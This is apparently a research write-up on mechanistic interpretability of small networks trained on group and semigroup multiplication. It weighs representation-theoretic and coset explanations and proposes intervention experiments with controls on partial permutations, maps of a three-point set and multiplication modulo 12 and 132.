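Since characters fit both explanations, Stefanou's *Irreducible representations versus cosets* compares two groups of 104 elements that have the same character table. The dihedral group, which consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon, has 53 subgroups with two elements, while the dicyclic group has only one.

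A linear classifier could often predict the coset of ab from a network's activity with 100% accuracy. But a classifier given only the irreducible representations the network used did at least as well on average, so the cosets added no information to the representations. Brook found the same in a larger run of the experiment, across 105 pairs of trained networks.

The classifiers tested only for cosets of normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide. The subgroups behind the neuron for object 1 and place 5 are not normal, and neither are the 52 subgroups that each contain one reflection, so the test omits most of the cosets in dispute. The evidence is also correlational. The directions that separate cosets filled all 64 dimensions of the network's internal activity, so deleting them would have left nothing to compare. Brook estimates that a network four times as wide would have enough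 spare dimensions for a deletion test.

A second measurement compares how well full matrices and characters alone explain the scores, and its result depended on the number of runs. With 27 pairs of networks, the advantage of full matrices did not differ significantly between the dihedral and dicyclic groups (p = 0.25), which Stefanou called a real null result. With 105 pairs, the advantage was significantly larger for the dihedral group (0.063, against 0.038 for the dicyclic group; p = 0.0019), the opposite of the prediction. Brook concludes that the experiment does not show that networks multiply matrices.

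### What a good fit leaves open

The same problem arises for semigroups, since a complete set of irreducible representations can often fit even a memorised table or a list of cosets. Brook therefore compared cosets only with the four or five representations, out of 29, that each network used most. Even a small set of features should be compared with a baseline. On 34 elements, any ten independent features explain on average 10/34, or about 29%, of the energy of a random function. Ten features from representation theory should explain much more than that, and more than the same number of features from a rival explanation.

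A low percentage of explained variance is not conclusive either. On addition modulo 113, where researchers already knew the circuit, the predicted formula explained only about 55% of the variance in Brook's scores. But a network restricted to three frequencies kept 97% accuracy, and removing any one of them raised the loss sharply. The 71% that Chen and colleagues report for invertible products is hard to interpret without a similar calibration against a known circuit.

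Deleting features can also give a result that was certain in advance. Suppose a researcher describes a network's features of the product using all the irreducible representations of the 34 partial permutations, then deletes the block whose apex is the class of one-point maps. Every remaining block gives the same matrix to the empty map and the nine one-point maps, so the network must get at least 567 of the 1,156 products wrong, whatever algorithm it uses. An informative experiment should fit only the features that an explanation names, change those, and leave the rest of the activity in place.

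In a group, averaging over all pairs (a, b) with the same product ab reduces any feature of a alone to a constant, because every a occurs equally often. In a semigroup, some values of a can occur more often than others, so averaging does not remove these features. For example, a product of partial permutations is a full permutation only if both inputs are, so a feature that records whether a is a full permutation can look like a feature of the product. The fit should therefore include features of a, b and ab together.

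### A proposed test on three operations

The proposal is to fix the criteria for success, then train 100 one-hidden-layer networks on each operation from different random starts. In each intervention, the experimenter would change features of ab in the hidden layer and record the scores of all candidates, including those outside the correct J-class.

#### The 34 partial permutations of three points

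Of the seven irreducible representations, only the three-dimensional one whose apex is the class of one-point maps gives every element a different matrix. Each of its nine entries shows whether the product ab sends a given point i to a given point j, so nine features are enough to identify every product.

If a network uses only these features, adding an arrow such as 1→2 to a map must always change the product features in the same way. A researcher could measure these changes on the empty map and the nine one-point maps, then use them to predict the network's activity for the 24 larger maps.

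The intervention sets the feature for 1→2 to zero. In 147 of the 1,156 products, the network should then answer with the same map minus this arrow:

| Correct product | Products affected | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The one-point map 1→2 | 63 | The empty map |
| A two-point map containing 1→2 | 72 | The other arrow alone |
| A permutation containing 1→2 | 12 | The other two arrows |

The other 1,009 answers should not change. A network that first finds the J-class and then applies GCR inside it should instead keep choosing answers from the original class. This test does not work for permutation groups, because a permutation matrix with one entry removed is no longer a permutation matrix.

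If the predicted answers do not appear, the network does not rely on these nine features alone. It might also use other blocks, which a researcher could add one at a time. If no small set of blocks predicted the larger maps better than the same number of rival features, that would be evidence against the network using representations at all.

The nine entries are also yes-or-no tests like those for cosets, so even a successful intervention would not show how the neurons multiply. Wu and colleagues' circuit is a natural candidate for how they do it. The circuit relies on matrices that, like their transposes, permute a set of vectors. For partial permutations, the matrix and its transpose each send every one of the three coordinate vectors to a coordinate vector or to zero, and much of the construction could therefore carry over. But for maps that merge points, the transpose can send one vector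 to a sum of several, so the argument fails.

#### The 27 maps of a three-point set to itself

The irreducible representations do not distinguish the three constant maps. Of the 729 products, 261 are constant maps, 87 of each. A network that uses only irreducible representations therefore makes at least 174 errors, so its accuracy is at most 76.1%.

A geometric picture shows what is missing. Put the three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Each map then extends to the plane as

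x ↦ Ax + v.

The 2 × 2 matrices A form an irreducible representation. The vector v is the position to which a map moves the centre, and it cannot be obtained from the irreducible representations. Permutations leave the centre in place, so v = 0. A constant map collapses the triangle onto one corner, so A = 0 and v points to that corner. Together, the four entries of A and the two of v distinguish all 27 maps from one another.

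The intervention sets A or v to zero:

| Product | Number of products | Errors with v = 0 | Errors with A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant map | 261 | At least 174 | None |
| Map with a two-point image | 432 | None | At least 288 |
| Permutation | 36 | None | At least 30 |

The prediction of "none" for two-point images assumes a readout that chooses the candidate whose 3 × 3 matrix of zeros and ones is closest. The other predictions hold for any readout that uses only A and v.

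A network that still distinguishes the constant maps when v = 0 must store this information elsewhere. The prediction would also fail if setting A to zero changed the answers for constant maps. A researcher could test the features on new elements, as with the partial permutations. A, v and a constant together give seven functions, so measurements on seven suitable maps should predict the other 20. Seven arbitrary functions would explain on average 26% of a random function's energy.

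#### Multiplication modulo 12

Irreducible representations alone limit accuracy to 75%, because they merge three pairs of numbers. Three extra features separate these pairs by marking the numbers with remainder 2 modulo 4. The intervention sets these features to zero. This should change every answer of 2 to 8, 10 to 4 and 6 to 0, while the other 108 of the 144 products stay correct.

If the network still told the pairs apart, it would have to be using something other than these three features. But the predicted errors would not prove that it uses 2 × 2 matrices. A network that counts factors of 2, stopping at two, would make the same errors, because its count is a combination of the same features. The embedding could help distinguish these two kinds of network. If the network counts, the average positions of odd numbers, numbers with remainder 2 modulo 4, and multiples of 4 should lie at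 equal steps along a line. If it has separate features for "odd" and "remainder 2", those positions would form the corners of a triangle.

The table may be too small for grokking. Brook's networks never generalised on groups with fewer than 20 elements, whose tables have fewer than 400 entries. But Wu and colleagues obtained useful accuracy bounds for networks trained on 80% of the 576 products of permutations of four objects, so the tables with 729 and 1,156 entries may be large enough. For multiplication modulo 12, a network could train on the whole table, but that would leave no products for testing generalisation. Multiplication modulo 132 = 4 · 3 · 11 is a better main experiment because it has 17,424 products and the same 75% limit. The corresponding intervention should change 4,356 answers.

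### Controls

The interventions need controls that could produce the same results without the proposed circuit:

- Shuffle the elements across J-classes, keeping the class sizes, and repeat the fits. Then shuffle only within classes. If the fit survives the second shuffle, the features encode the class but not the element.
- Compare each set of features with an equally large rival set. For multiplication modulo 132, the rivals include ordinary Fourier waves in numerical order and capped counts of prime factors.
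- Repeat the interventions on networks that have memorised a random table with the same answer frequencies. If the predicted errors appear there too, they say little about the algorithm.
- Build a network by hand that uses the proposed features, and check that the measurements find them. Stefanou planted known signals in artificial activity for the same reason.
- Report every run, including failures, because an explanation can fit only some of the networks that reach high accuracy.

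Each fit should also cover the scores of all candidates, since Chen and colleagues' fit covered only those in the correct class.

### What researchers have already done on groups

Much of this plan has precedent. Chughtai and colleagues deleted the predicted features and also replaced hidden neurons with exact matrix entries, which lowered the loss by 70%. Brook compared cosets with a limited set of representations. Wu and colleagues ran interventions on a group where the coset explanation had to be false, and also checked whole circuits with proofs of accuracy.

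For operations without inverses, Chen and colleagues have used a few such controls but have not yet published interventions. The tests that remove one arrow from a partial permutation, or the vector v from a constant map, appear to be new.
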